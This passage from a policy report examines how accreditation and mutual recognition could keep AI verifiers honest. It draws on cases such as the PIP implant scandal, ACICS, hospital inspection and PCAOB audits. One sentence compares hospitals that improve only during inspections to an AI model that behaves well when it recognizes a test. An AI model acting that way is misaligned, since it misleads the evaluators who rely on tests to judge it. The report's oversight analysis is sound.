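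Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and auditors would try harder if they could tell which jobs were tests. The clearinghouse would therefore have to mix the tests in with ordinary audits and keep inventing new faults. It would also need someone to act on the reports. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut their pollution when they could expect an honest reading to reach a regulator that punished the worst offenders.

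## Whether accreditation keeps verifiers honest

False reports were common in Gujarat even though the regulator could already decertify audit firms that filed them. Supporters of accredited certification expect accreditation bodies and the authorities that designate notified bodies to do better, by recognizing bad work and removing the verifiers responsible. But these overseers can be careless, underqualified or too close to the firms they oversee, just as verifiers can.

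### What an accreditation body looks at

An accreditation body first reviews documents such as a certifier's procedures, staff qualifications and rules on conflicts of interest. Its assessors then visit the certifier's office and read a sample of client files. They also visit clients to watch the certifier's staff conduct audits. ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies, requires an assessment at least every two years and a full reassessment at least every five. A certifier that doesn't correct its faults can lose some or all of its accreditation.

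These checks catch disorganized work more reliably than they catch weak testing. A certifier usually knows which audit the assessors will watch and can send its best people. A tidy file shows that staff followed the procedure, but the procedure itself may be poor. An assessor who watches a laboratory attack the shop's agent has to be fairly good at such attacks to notice that they are weak.

### How capture happens

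Accreditation capture is the state in which an overseer serves the interests of verifiers, or of their clients, over those of the people who rely on certificates. Nobody has to take a bribe for this to happen. It can come about in four ordinary ways:

- **Fees.** Accreditation bodies charge the verifiers they accredit, so each one they remove costs them income.
- **Shared personnel.** The people who understand the work well enough to judge it have often done it for a verifier, and may want to do so again.
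- **Borrowed standards.** Verifiers and their clients sit on the committees that write the rules, because they know the most about the subject.
- **Cost of removal.** When a large verifier loses its status, all its clients need a new one at the same time.

Removing a verifier is much more disruptive when there are few others to take over its work. Suppose 120 AI companies need certificates and 20 verifiers share them equally. If one is removed, each of the others takes on about 5 percent more work. If there are only three verifiers, the remaining two each take on 50 percent more. An overseer with three verifiers therefore has a defensible reason to give a bad one repeated chances.

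Oversight can also fail without capture. The verifier's mandate may not have covered what went wrong, or its staff may have looked in the right place but lacked the skill to recognize the fault. New rules can widen the mandate and better training can improve the staff's skill, but neither will help much if a captured verifier already knows about the problem and prefers not to act.

### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

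Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Up to 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants before French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's quality system in 1997 and renewed its approval three times.

According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, the EU's medical-device directive required TÜV to inspect the manufacturer's quality system, examine the design file for the implants, and return to check that the company was still following the approved system. TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all of them announced, and never examined an implant.

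When PIP's staff heard that auditors were coming, they hid the unapproved gel and deleted purchases of it from the company's database, but they did not add fake purchases of the approved gel. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court, PIP bought no approved gel in 2004, a year in which it made about 20,000 of the implants. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department that November. Comparing gel purchases with implant production would have shown them that something was wrong, and a call to the only approved supplier would have confirmed it.

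The courts had to decide whether TÜV was required to make that comparison. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps if it had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but left the conditions for claiming damages to national law.

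National courts then disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because nothing presented to it showed that TÜV knew, or should have known, about the fraud before her operation. In France, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in 2015, but the Cour de cassation overturned that ruling in 2018. In another case, the Aix-en-Provence court found TÜV liable and awarded provisional sums of €3,000 each to 13,456 women, according to its *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) also found TÜV liable three months later, but only for a period that Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* gives as September 2006 to April 2010.

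In May 2023, the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV had failed in its duty of vigilance. It sent the question of damages to another court because the Aix judges had held TÜV responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began in late 2002. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further rulings from 2024 that accept the certifier's liability.

The threat of being sued should make a verifier more careful, but the lawsuits against TÜV were slow and their outcomes hard to predict. Thirteen years after the discovery, French courts were still deciding how much TÜV owed and for which years.

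### What joint assessments found

TÜV's habits were not unusual. Notified bodies had the power to visit manufacturers unannounced, but the European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014) says they were not using it when the scandal broke. The national authorities that oversaw them had let this continue.

From February 2013, the Commission and the member states tried another kind of oversight, in which experts from the Commission and other countries joined the national authority when it assessed a notified body. An authority that had become used to its notified bodies now had to judge them in front of colleagues who were less familiar with them.

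By May 2014, the teams had assessed at least one body in 22 of the 23 countries that had any. Every assessment found between 5 and 20 failures to meet the requirements, and in about half the countries at least one was major. Only five of 22 bodies had made any unannounced visits. Another 14 had reserved the right to make them in contracts, terms or certificates, but had never used it.

The assessments had led to sanctions against at least five bodies when the teams had visited only twelve, according to Maxwell (2013) in *Notified bodies dropping like flies*. One body lost its designation completely, and several others stopped work before any assessment was announced. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 920/2013* (European Commission, 2013) made joint assessments compulsory for new and renewed designations. In April 2014, most of the 42 bodies that met with officials were trying out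 or already making unannounced visits.

The EU had roughly 80 notified bodies for medical devices when the reforms began. *Overview of NBs at each stage of the process* (2020) counted 49 under the old directives in December 2020, excluding those in Turkey. Only 18 had by then been designated under the stricter regulation that replaced the directives. The Austrian National Public Health Institute (2025) reported 51 under the new rules for devices and laboratory tests in March 2025. The counts cover slightly different groups, and some bodies left for other reasons, including Britain's departure from the EU, so joint assessments don't account for the whole decline.

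There is less evidence on quality. The European Commission's *PIP Action Plan* concludes that the assessments made authorities interpret the rules more consistently and helped ensure that only well-run, properly staffed bodies could operate. The Commission was judging its own program, and I know of no study that measured whether fewer dangerous devices reached patients afterwards. Strictness also slowed certification. In 2023, the EU gave manufacturers of many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to get new certificates, largely because the notified bodies could not handle all the applications in time.

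### ACICS loses its recognition twice

American colleges and hospitals use the word "accreditation" differently. Their accreditors inspect the colleges and hospitals themselves, so these accreditors are verifiers in this report's terms. A federal department oversees them by deciding which ones to recognize.

The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) was a verifier of this kind. It approved more than 200 colleges, many of them for-profit, and its approval let their students use federal grants and loans. Two of the largest companies it accredited collapsed. Corinthian Colleges closed its last campuses in April 2015, after state and federal investigations into false job-placement figures, while ACICS was still accrediting many of them. ITT Technical Institute closed in September 2016.

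The colleges paid ACICS's fees and also helped to run it, which goes beyond ordinary client pressure. ProPublica reported in 2015 that two-thirds of ACICS's commissioners, who made the final decisions on accreditation, were executives at for-profit colleges.

The Department of Education withdrew its recognition of ACICS in December 2016 and gave the colleges 18 months to find another accreditor. ACICS sued. In March 2018, a federal judge sent the case back to the department because it had failed to consider relevant evidence. The department, by then under a new administration, restored recognition that year. In February 2020, USA Today reported that ACICS had accredited a university in South Dakota where its reporters could find no students or teachers. The department ended recognition again in 2021 and rejected the final appeal in August 2022, when ACICS had fewer than 30 colleges left.

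Removing one discredited verifier therefore took more than six years from the June 2016 vote of the department's advisers. Part of the delay came from fair procedure, since a verifier should be able to challenge an overseer that ignores its evidence. But the delay also shows that having a written power to withdraw recognition doesn't mean an overseer will use it quickly.

### Private and public inspection of hospitals

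US hospitals can either pay a private accreditor or be surveyed by a state agency. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 privately accredited hospitals with 1,063 surveyed by state agencies. The study used about 4.2 million admissions of older patients and adjusted for differences in age, illness and type of hospital.

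| Outcome | Privately accredited | State-surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, six kinds of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

In the study, only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. Hospitals accredited by The Joint Commission, which dominates the market, also did no better than those accredited by its smaller rivals.

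The two groups of hospitals were very different. Of the state-surveyed ones, 93 percent had fewer than 100 beds and 62 percent were rural. Adjustment may not remove all the effects of these differences. Lam and colleagues expected better-resourced hospitals to choose accreditation, which would have made accreditation look more useful than it was. The study also doesn't show that inspection is useless, because every hospital in it was inspected in some way.

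Pellegrini (2019) replied that Lam and colleagues had used the wrong measures and that 135 of 170 published statistical studies favored accreditation or certification. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, likewise found 15 studies that reported better clinical outcomes and five that found no effect. Many of these studies addressed a different question, such as whether hospitals that comply well with the standards do better than those that comply badly. Pellegrini mainly argued that researchers should look at the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve, which implies that it isn't designed to improve all the outcomes patients care about.

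*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* suggests that inspections can improve care temporarily. The study compared Medicare admissions at 1,984 hospitals during Joint Commission visits with admissions in the three weeks before and after. Patients admitted during the week of the visit were less likely to die, but mortality then returned to its earlier level. The hospitals were evidently capable of better care than they usually gave, much like an AI model that behaves well when it recognizes a test.

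### Capture, a narrow mandate or a lack of skill

The three cases have different explanations.

| Case | Capture | Narrow mandate | Lack of skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | Possible: authorities let notified bodies leave a power unused, but there is no direct evidence of favoritism | Strong: no general duty to test implants or arrive unannounced | Partial: many bodies had gaps in staff qualifications, but comparing gel with implants took little expertise |
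| ACICS | Strong for ACICS itself, where clients held most of the votes; disputed for the department | Weak: federal criteria covered student achievement | Weak: the investigations were public |
| Hospitals | Weak: hospitals surveyed by public agencies did not have clearly better outcomes | Strong: inspectors look mainly at facilities and procedures | Little evidence either way |

PIP is the hardest case to classify. A narrow mandate explains why nobody cut open an implant, but not why auditors who had checked the purchasing department missed a year with no gel purchases. The French courts called that negligence. Lack of skill was a problem elsewhere in the sector. Clinica's *EU notified body joint assessments* reports that some notified bodies could not prove their assessors were qualified.

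A buyer who blames every false pass on corruption would therefore choose the wrong remedy in at least one of these cases. Replacing The Joint Commission's board would probably not lower mortality if its inspectors still checked the same things.

### Inspecting the auditors of company accounts

US accounting firms used to review one another. Now the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects them. The PCAOB is the model for the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose, and its design blocks several of the ways that audit firms could capture their overseer. Its money comes mainly from a levy on listed companies, not from the audit firms, and no more than two of its five members may be accountants. It also writes its own auditing standards.

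The board's inspectors pick a sample of a firm's audits, often risky ones, then read the working papers and question the staff. The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It publishes the faults it finds in individual audits without naming the clients. It keeps criticisms of the firm's general quality control private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months, which gives the firm a reason to fix them.

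The best evidence that inspection improves audits comes from outside the United States. Many foreign firms audit companies listed on American exchanges, but some governments refused to let PCAOB inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors the inspectors could reach with auditors they could not. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups had looked similar before inspections began.

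The comparison is fairly convincing because governments, not audit firms, decided which firms could be inspected, though countries that refused inspections may have differed in other ways. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) also reports that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after inspections began, as they would if they trusted the figures more.

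By contrast, Lennox and Pittman (2010) found in *Auditing the Auditors* that companies did not seem to use the board's published reports to tell good audit firms from bad ones. Together, the studies suggest that inspection worked mainly by putting pressure on the firms, and much less by helping clients choose.

Even this overseer had trouble with shared personnel. KPMG hired a former employee of the board who brought confidential information about which audits the board planned to inspect, and other leaks followed. KPMG staff then revised working papers before the inspectors arrived. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The episode is embarrassing for the board, but it also suggests that the board was not captured, since KPMG would have had little reason to cheat on a captured overseer's inspections.

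### The small world of AI verification

The conditions for capture are unusually strong in AI because few people are expert at attacking frontier models, and developers, verifiers and governments all want to hire them. Someone who judges a laboratory's work for an accreditation body this year may apply for a job at that laboratory, or at its largest client, next year. A long cooling-off period would reduce the temptation but also discourage some of the few qualified people from taking accreditation work.

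California's SB 813 is an example of the problem of borrowed standards. According to the final text in GovBuddy, the state's working groups on standards and on the criteria for designating verifiers must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know where these systems fail, and each has a reason to object if a rival tries to write a rule around its own product. But competitors can agree that a test should be cheap and easy to pass. The state agency makes the final decision and must report the groups' findings to the legislature. Undue influence would be easier to spot if the agency also published who proposed each requirement and who asked to weaken it.

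The law offers some protection against slower changes by requiring each designated verifier to report every year on its methods and on changes in its funding or governance that affect its independence. The verifier may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify what it removes.

The clearinghouse proposed in the Federation of American Scientists memo would both accredit auditors and assign them to developers. If it had only three accredited auditors and many developers waiting, removing one would make its own staff's job of assigning auditors harder. Giving accreditation and assignment to separate offices would help. EU medical device law has a similar safeguard. The articles reproduced in MedDeviceGuide's *Notified bodies* forbid the authority that oversees notified bodies from doing any work those bodies do commercially, and require it to have enough competent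 staff permanently available.

An inspector of AI verifiers would also have to attack some certified agents again to check whether the verifier missed something, whereas a financial inspector can often tell this from an auditor's working papers.

The PIP case also suggests an easier check. Since 2013, the Commission has recommended that notified bodies compare the quantity of a crucial raw material with the number of finished products, where swapping the material could be dangerous. An AI verifier could compare the number of conversations in the logs the software company provides with the number the model's host billed for. If the host billed for two million and the logs contain 1.6 million, someone should account for the missing 400,000.

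### Early signs of capture

Capture is hard to prove while it is happening, but some of its symptoms are countable. Each can also have an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer almost never sanctions anyone | The verifiers are good | Test a random sample of certified systems again |
| Verifiers have powers that none of them uses | The powers are unnecessary | Order some unannounced checks and compare the results |
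| One verifier supplies much of the overseer's income | It has won clients by doing good work | Compare its false-pass rate with those of smaller verifiers |
| Staff often move between the overseer and the firms it oversees | Expertise is scarce | See whether decisions favor former or future employers |
| Public warnings go unanswered for months | The overseer needs time to gather evidence | Publish the dates of each warning, inquiry and decision |

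Repeat tests are probably the most useful item, and US hospitals already have a version of them. State surveyors reinspect a sample of accredited hospitals, and the federal government reports how often these surveyors find serious faults that the private accreditor missed.

Suppose an AI overseer retested 100 certified customer-service agents and found that 15 leaked data. That result alone could reflect a narrow mandate, if the certificates had never covered the attacks that worked, or a lack of skill, if the verifiers had tried those attacks badly. The overseer's response would be better evidence of the cause. It could widen the requirements, retrain the verifiers or suspend the worst of them. If it had done none of these a year later and retesting gave a similar result, capture would be the most likely explanation.

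## Whether a certificate can be trusted across borders

An overseer that retests certified agents can suspend a bad verifier in its own country but usually has no power over one abroad. Suppose the company behind the customer-service agent is in Japan, the shop is in France, and a Japanese laboratory has certified the agent. The shop then depends on a verifier that no French authority oversees. If the shop insists on a French certificate instead, the company has to pay for nearly the same tests twice.

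### Verifiers, test results and rules

A country can recognize foreign verifiers, foreign test results or foreign rules. If France recognizes the Japanese laboratory as a verifier, the laboratory may check the agent against the rules that apply in France. If France recognizes only the laboratory's test results, it accepts the finding that the agent leaked twice in 5,000 conversations but decides for itself whether two leaks are too many. If France recognizes Japan's rules, it accepts any agent that meets them, even where those rules differ from its own.

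Recognizing another country's rules takes the most trust. Suppose Japan counted only disclosing an address as a leak, while France also counted confirming that someone has an account. A Japanese certificate could then be correct even though the agent it covers breaks the French rule.

Governments rarely recognize each other's rules. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, found only two examples, one inside the EU and one between Australia and New Zealand. Both depend on unusually deep economic integration. Elsewhere, governments usually recognize each other's verifiers, so a body in the exporting country tests products against the importing country's rules, and the importing country keeps its own safety goals. Of the 99 trade agreements in the study, 41 percent required or promoted recognition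 of the results of conformity assessment. None required or promoted recognition of rules, though a third encouraged countries to consider accepting particular foreign rules as equivalent.

### How accreditation bodies vouch for one another

Accreditation bodies have their own voluntary arrangements, which do not bind governments. Until the end of 2025, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran one worldwide arrangement and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which dealt mainly with certifiers, ran another. According to ILAC's *A short History of the Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, the members endorsed a merger in 2019 and registered the new organization in New Zealand in December 2024.

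Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) on 1 January 2026. *Global ACI Recognition*, from the European association of accreditation bodies (EA), lists 126 accreditation bodies as full members that month, along with six regional groups. Accreditations made under the old arrangements remain valid. The old marks may stay in use until about 2029, so until then a buyer may see any of three marks with the same standing.

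Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026) advises regulators to ask for certificates from verifiers whose accreditation body has signed the arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope." This condition matters because an accreditation body that is good at judging calibration laboratories may know nothing about AI.

Membership depends on peer evaluation, in which accreditation bodies examine one another. In the Asia-Pacific region, APAC (2026), the regional association, sets out the process for a new member:

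1. The applicant must have been fully operational for at least three years and have accredited at least two verifiers in each field it applies for.
2. APAC appoints a team leader, who picks a team from other accreditation bodies. APAC avoids using the same leader twice in a row and tries to prevent two bodies from evaluating each other within a short time.
3. The team reads documents, interviews staff and watches the applicant's assessors at work on verifiers.
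4. The applicant responds to the team's findings, and a panel of at least two other people reviews the report.
5. A council of APAC members decides whether to recognize the applicant. Another full evaluation follows within four years.

The evaluators donate their time, and the body under evaluation pays their travel costs. That removes one source of client pressure, but the members know that an evaluator may later be an applicant. Outsiders cannot easily check for leniency because the reports are generally confidential.

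The evaluators are also several steps removed from the product. They observe an assessor who is observing an auditor, who may be reading the developer's account of its own tests. Global ACI also evaluates each regional group, which adds another layer. This process can show that an accreditation body is orderly and independent, but it is weak evidence that a laboratory can find ways to make an AI agent fail.

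APAC already lists AI management systems among the fields its arrangement covers. A member already recognized for management systems can add a new field by declaring that it meets the requirements. APAC's (2025) classification of the two AI standards, ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006, appears to allow this. A committee reviews the declaration, but evaluators need not watch an AI assessment until the next full evaluation, up to four years later. This shortcut is reasonable for management-system audits, which follow similar methods in many fields. It would be much riskier for laboratories that test AI agents by attacking them, because little of that skill carries over from older kinds of testing.

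Members promise to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent, but BSI has three for ISO/IEC 42001, the last added in March (BSI, 2026). One would be enough if every buyer considered them equivalent. BSI may have wanted the publicity, but it may also have customers who trust an accreditation body more if they know it.

### The EU–US agreement of 1998

Governments have tried to make cross-border acceptance of certificates legally binding. The 1998 *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* between the European Community and the United States had annexes for six kinds of product, each with its own rules for accepting the other side's tests, certificates or inspections, but the results were very uneven.

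| Annex | What happened |
|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | It works. |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices disturb one another) | It works. |
| Recreational boats | It has not operated since 2006. |
| Electrical safety | It never worked. |
| Medical devices | It never worked. |
| Inspections of medicine factories | It started in November 2017 and covered every EU country by July 2019. |

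By 2016, according to Correia de Brito and colleagues, the working annexes covered only a fifth of the trade value the two sides had expected.

The two successful annexes cover industries whose manufacturers need their devices to work together, use international technical standards and often have suppliers in many countries, so delays in testing cost them money. The measurements are also fairly easy to repeat. A laboratory in Texas and one in Bavaria can measure the same radio's emissions and compare the numbers. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that American certifiers can apply to become EU notified bodies in these fields. To prepare for Britain's departure from the EU, the United States and Britain copied these provisions into their own agreement (NIST 2020).

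The EU and the US failed to recognize each other's electrical safety certification largely because they disagreed about who should do the checking. The EU lets manufacturers declare that many electrical products are safe and checks them later. The US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, requires employers to use equipment that a nationally recognized laboratory has already tested. In December 2010 OSHA refused an EU request to adopt the European system, as reported in Safety+Health's *OSHA decides against using EU's electrical safety system*. Orgalim (2023), which represents European technology manufacturers, was still asking for more European certifiers to qualify under the American system.

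The plan for medical devices was more cautious. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would rely on European assessments only after three years of joint work to show they were equivalent. MD+DI, a trade magazine, reported that many FDA staff privately disagreed with the agency's favorable public position. The transition was slow, and Clinica's *EU/US devices trade agreement not yet awhile* reported that officials had still not finished listing the approved assessment bodies.

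Europe relied on private notified bodies to assess medical devices, while in the United States the FDA approved them. TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), from an alliance of European and American consumer groups, called the devices annex unacceptable because it handed regulators' duties to private entities in another country. The groups' general concern about oversight looks reasonable after the PIP scandal, which exposed how uneven notified bodies were. A signed annex can also stay in the regulations after it has stopped being useful. The FDA's rules for this one were still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), more than 20 years after the signing.

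The medicines annex succeeded only after the US and EU replaced the original plan. That plan also had a three-year transition, which ended without recognition. A 2012 US law gave the FDA clearer authority to rely on foreign inspections, and the two sides agreed a new annex in 2017. The FDA assessed each EU country's inspectorate separately, partly by observing audits of its work. It accepted eight countries on 1 November 2017 and the last, Slovakia, on 11 July 2019, 21 years after the original signing. Either side may still inspect a factory itself.

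This timetable is discouraging for AI, since both sides had public inspectors and detailed manufacturing rules from the start. But it also suggests a workable method: admitting verifiers one at a time after watching them work, because admitting all of a country's verifiers at once means trusting even the weakest of them.

### Why governments cut back the recognition of security certificates

A more direct precedent for AI is the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, because its certificates address resistance to attack. It covers IT products such as operating systems, smart cards and network equipment. A laboratory evaluates the product, and a national body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The other member countries recognize that certificate up to an agreed level.

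Evaluation Assurance Levels run from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means that the laboratory examined the product more deeply and, at some levels, tried to defeat it as a more capable attacker would. The product does not necessarily have more or better protections.

Members originally recognized one another's certificates up to EAL4. In 2014 they signed a new arrangement that generally limits recognition to certificates up to EAL2, but allows it up to EAL4 if the laboratory used a collaborative protection profile, a shared set of requirements and tests for one type of product.

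The old certificates were hard to compare. A manufacturer could write its own security target, the document that states what the product protects and against whom. So two firewalls could both have EAL4 certificates after meeting quite different requirements. Even a published profile could make generous assumptions. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002 against a profile that assumed its users were not hostile. Someone who knew only the level might have expected protection from determined attackers.

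Deeper evaluations also depend more on the laboratory's skill. At EAL2 a laboratory considers attackers with basic abilities, while at EAL4 it must search more thoroughly for weaknesses and consider somewhat stronger attackers. A foreign government can't learn from the certificate how good that search was. The members wanted results that other laboratories could reproduce, at a reasonable cost, and shared profiles helped by specifying what every laboratory had to do.

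With fixed tests, a laboratory that follows the profile closely may stop looking for attacks its authors did not foresee. A group of European countries partially solved this problem for smart cards, and continued to recognize certificates at much higher levels. Their laboratories and manufacturers shared knowledge of attacks and rated each one by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it required. This gave different laboratories a common scale without limiting them to fixed tests.

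The EU has since moved this work into its own certification scheme, but some of the old difficulties remain. EA (2026) reports that accreditation bodies met in April to discuss problems with accrediting laboratories for the scheme, including how to define what each laboratory is competent to test. IT security evaluators have had decades to agree on such definitions, whereas attacks on AI agents change every few months.

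An AI certificate that promises "high resistance to manipulation" would have much the same weakness as an old EAL4 certificate. Governments could more safely recognize a certificate that states only which attacks a laboratory tried. For customer-service agents, a shared profile could define what counts as a leak, list the attacks every laboratory must try, and reserve part of the testing time for new ones.

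### Trying three verifiers and showing one certificate

Recognition also gives a developer more verifiers to choose from. If each of them gives an unstable system a false pass with probability *p*, independently of the others, a developer who tries *n* verifiers gets at least one pass with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.2, the results are:

- One verifier: 20 percent.
- Three verifiers: 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent.
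- Five verifiers: 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent.

Every verifier in this example is equally good, and none is dishonest. The developer only has to hide the failures and publish the pass.

A developer with a bad system gains less from trying several verifiers if they use the same tests and make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are identical, a developer with a 20 percent chance of passing at one verifier has the same chance however many it tries. The developer gains more if one verifier is known to be lenient. Suppose nine verifiers each pass a bad system 10 percent of the time and a tenth passes it 60 percent of the time. The average is 15 percent, but a developer that knows these rates will choose the tenth and have a 60 percent chance.

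A shared register of failed applications would let buyers see a developer's earlier attempts. The effect can be large. Suppose 200 of 1,000 customer-service agents leak data. Each verifier passes a leaking agent 20 percent of the time and a sound one 90 percent of the time. Every developer submits its agent, unchanged, to new verifiers until one passes it or three have failed it.

| What the register shows | Agents with this record | Leaking agents among them |
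|---|---|---|
| Passed at the first attempt | 760 | 40 (5%) |
| Failed once, then passed | 104 | 32 (31%) |
| Failed twice, then passed | 33 | 26 (78%) |
| All certified agents, if buyers see no register | 897 | 98 (11%) |

All 897 certificates look the same unless a register shows the shop which agents failed earlier tests. An agent with two earlier failures probably leaks. Requiring three passes out of three would also keep out nearly all the leaking agents, but it would reject 27 percent of the sound ones.

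A register must not put developers who fix a fault at a disadvantage. If the Japanese laboratory finds a leak and the agent passes after the company restricts the database, the attestation process has worked as it should. Each entry should therefore identify the exact version tested and describe what changed before the next attempt. It should also link versions of the same product, so that a developer cannot get a clean record by changing one word in the instructions.

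Verifiers would have to record each application before testing begins. Otherwise a developer who expected to fail could withdraw and leave no trace. A developer could still avoid the record by paying a consultant to run the likely tests in private. Such a rehearsal is useful if it leads to repairs, but it defeats the purpose of the record if it only helps the developer find the most lenient verifier.

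Under the EU's AI Act, an applicant for technical assessment must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must tell one another about approvals and certificates they refuse, suspend or withdraw. But these rules do not create a public list of failed applications, and they do not cover private schemes or verifiers that work only under another country's law.

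Existing mutual recognition agreements are a poor basis for a register. Correia de Brito and colleagues cite a World Trade Organization study that found many countries did not record how many certificates or test reports they had issued under these agreements.

### What exists for AI

Under Article 39 of the AI Act, a body established outside the EU may do the work of a notified body if the EU has an agreement with its country. The body must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. A body recognized this way would still apply EU rules. The EU's 1998 agreement with the United States has no annex for AI, so an American certifier cannot use it to assess AI systems in general. The certifier could instead set up a company in the EU and apply for designation there.

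According to EA, Europe's carbon border rules instead require verifiers outside the EU who check the emissions behind certain imports to be accredited by a European body. A similar rule for AI would avoid relying on foreign overseers, but the European bodies would need enough experts to assess laboratories around the world.

National AI institutes have begun to compare their methods. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Later exercises involved more countries, first testing models in ten languages and then, in July 2025, testing AI agents. The agent tests checked for leaks of sensitive information, which is close to the shop's concern. The exercises were mainly meant to improve the methods, not to approve models, and taking part did not commit any country to accept another's verdict.

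This kind of work is valuable because it happens before anyone promises recognition. If two institutes get different results for the same model, they can find out whether the cause is the translation, the settings or the way they score answers. Language is a practical problem for the French shop too, because even if the Japanese laboratory tested the agent thoroughly in Japanese, that is weak evidence of how it will respond to a fraudster who writes in French.

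*適合性評価サブワーキンググループ（適合性評価 SWG） 2025 年度活動報告書* (2026) is a report from the conformity assessment working group at Japan's AI Safety Institute. The group wants Japan to use international standards and plan for mutual recognition, to avoid rules that only Japan follows. It also doubts that traditional certificates suit AI, because one-off assessments of an organization, a product or a person may not keep up with services that change constantly and involve several companies.

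The group discussed the example of a restaurant robot that works under a human manager and among customers who may suddenly step into its path. Checking the robot alone would leave out how the manager supervises it and how the restaurant organizes the work. The group's provisional idea is to combine certification of the organization with assessments of the machine and the people who work with it. It has not decided who should own such a scheme.

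Japan AISI reports that some accreditation bodies in the United States, South Korea, India, the Netherlands and Singapore were already accrediting AI certifiers before ISO published its requirements for them in July 2025. APAC had agreed a year earlier to add AI management systems to its arrangement once those requirements appeared. In October 2025 an IAF committee left worldwide recognition for Global ACI to consider. Japan and the United States have mapped their AI risk guidelines to each other, which helps companies compare the two documents but does not make a Japanese audit valid in the United States.

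California's SB 813 offers a more limited kind of recognition in its clause on accepting substantially similar audits. According to the final text in GovBuddy, these audits must also meet the requirements of California's own section, so an audit from Japan or Illinois does not count just because it was valid there. The section is mainly about how California designates verifiers, so the agency will have to explain what it would use such an audit for. The clause could save a company from repeating tests, but California gives up very little control over the result.

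### What has to be common first

France can safely rely on the Japanese certificate only if the two countries define a leak the same way and set the same maximum leak rate. They also need a common way to describe an AI system, which assessors don't yet have.

The laboratories must also be comparably skilled. Peer evaluation of the bodies that accredit them is not enough to show this. Accreditation bodies already use proficiency tests, in which several laboratories measure the same thing and compare results. A test for AI laboratories could use planted leaks, as the proposed clearinghouse might. Ten leaks would be too few, because a laboratory that misses a fifth of them on average would still find all ten about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰). With 30 leaks, the chance of a perfect score falls to about 0.1 percent. The test would also have to include conversations in both Japanese and French.

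Countries have to share bad news about an agent as quickly as they share certificates. If the Japanese laboratory suspends its certificate after a change of model, the French shop should hear about it the same day. Countries should also agree to report failed applications and keep the right to retest an agent. The consumer groups warned in 2001 that mutual recognition can tie countries to shared standards and make improvements harder. To prevent this, an agreement could let any country add an attack to the tests as soon as someone discovers it, without waiting for all the others to approve.

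Until these conditions exist, France could recognize the Japanese test results but not the verdict. The Japanese laboratory would hand over its prompts, settings and complete records. A French laboratory could rerun a sample, spend a few days trying its own attacks in French, and decide whether the agent meets the French requirement. The company would avoid paying for all 5,000 conversations again, and France would not be bound by a lenient Japanese verdict.

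## How far to discount a claim that has no certificate

Suppose the French shop is also considering a rival agent whose maker gives the same promise about customers' data, but which no laboratory in any country has certified. The shop has to decide how far to discount the promise, meaning how much less to believe it because no trustworthy third party has attested to it. A well-known argument in economics supports assuming the worst, but only under conditions that AI agents rarely meet.

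### Why silence can give a seller away

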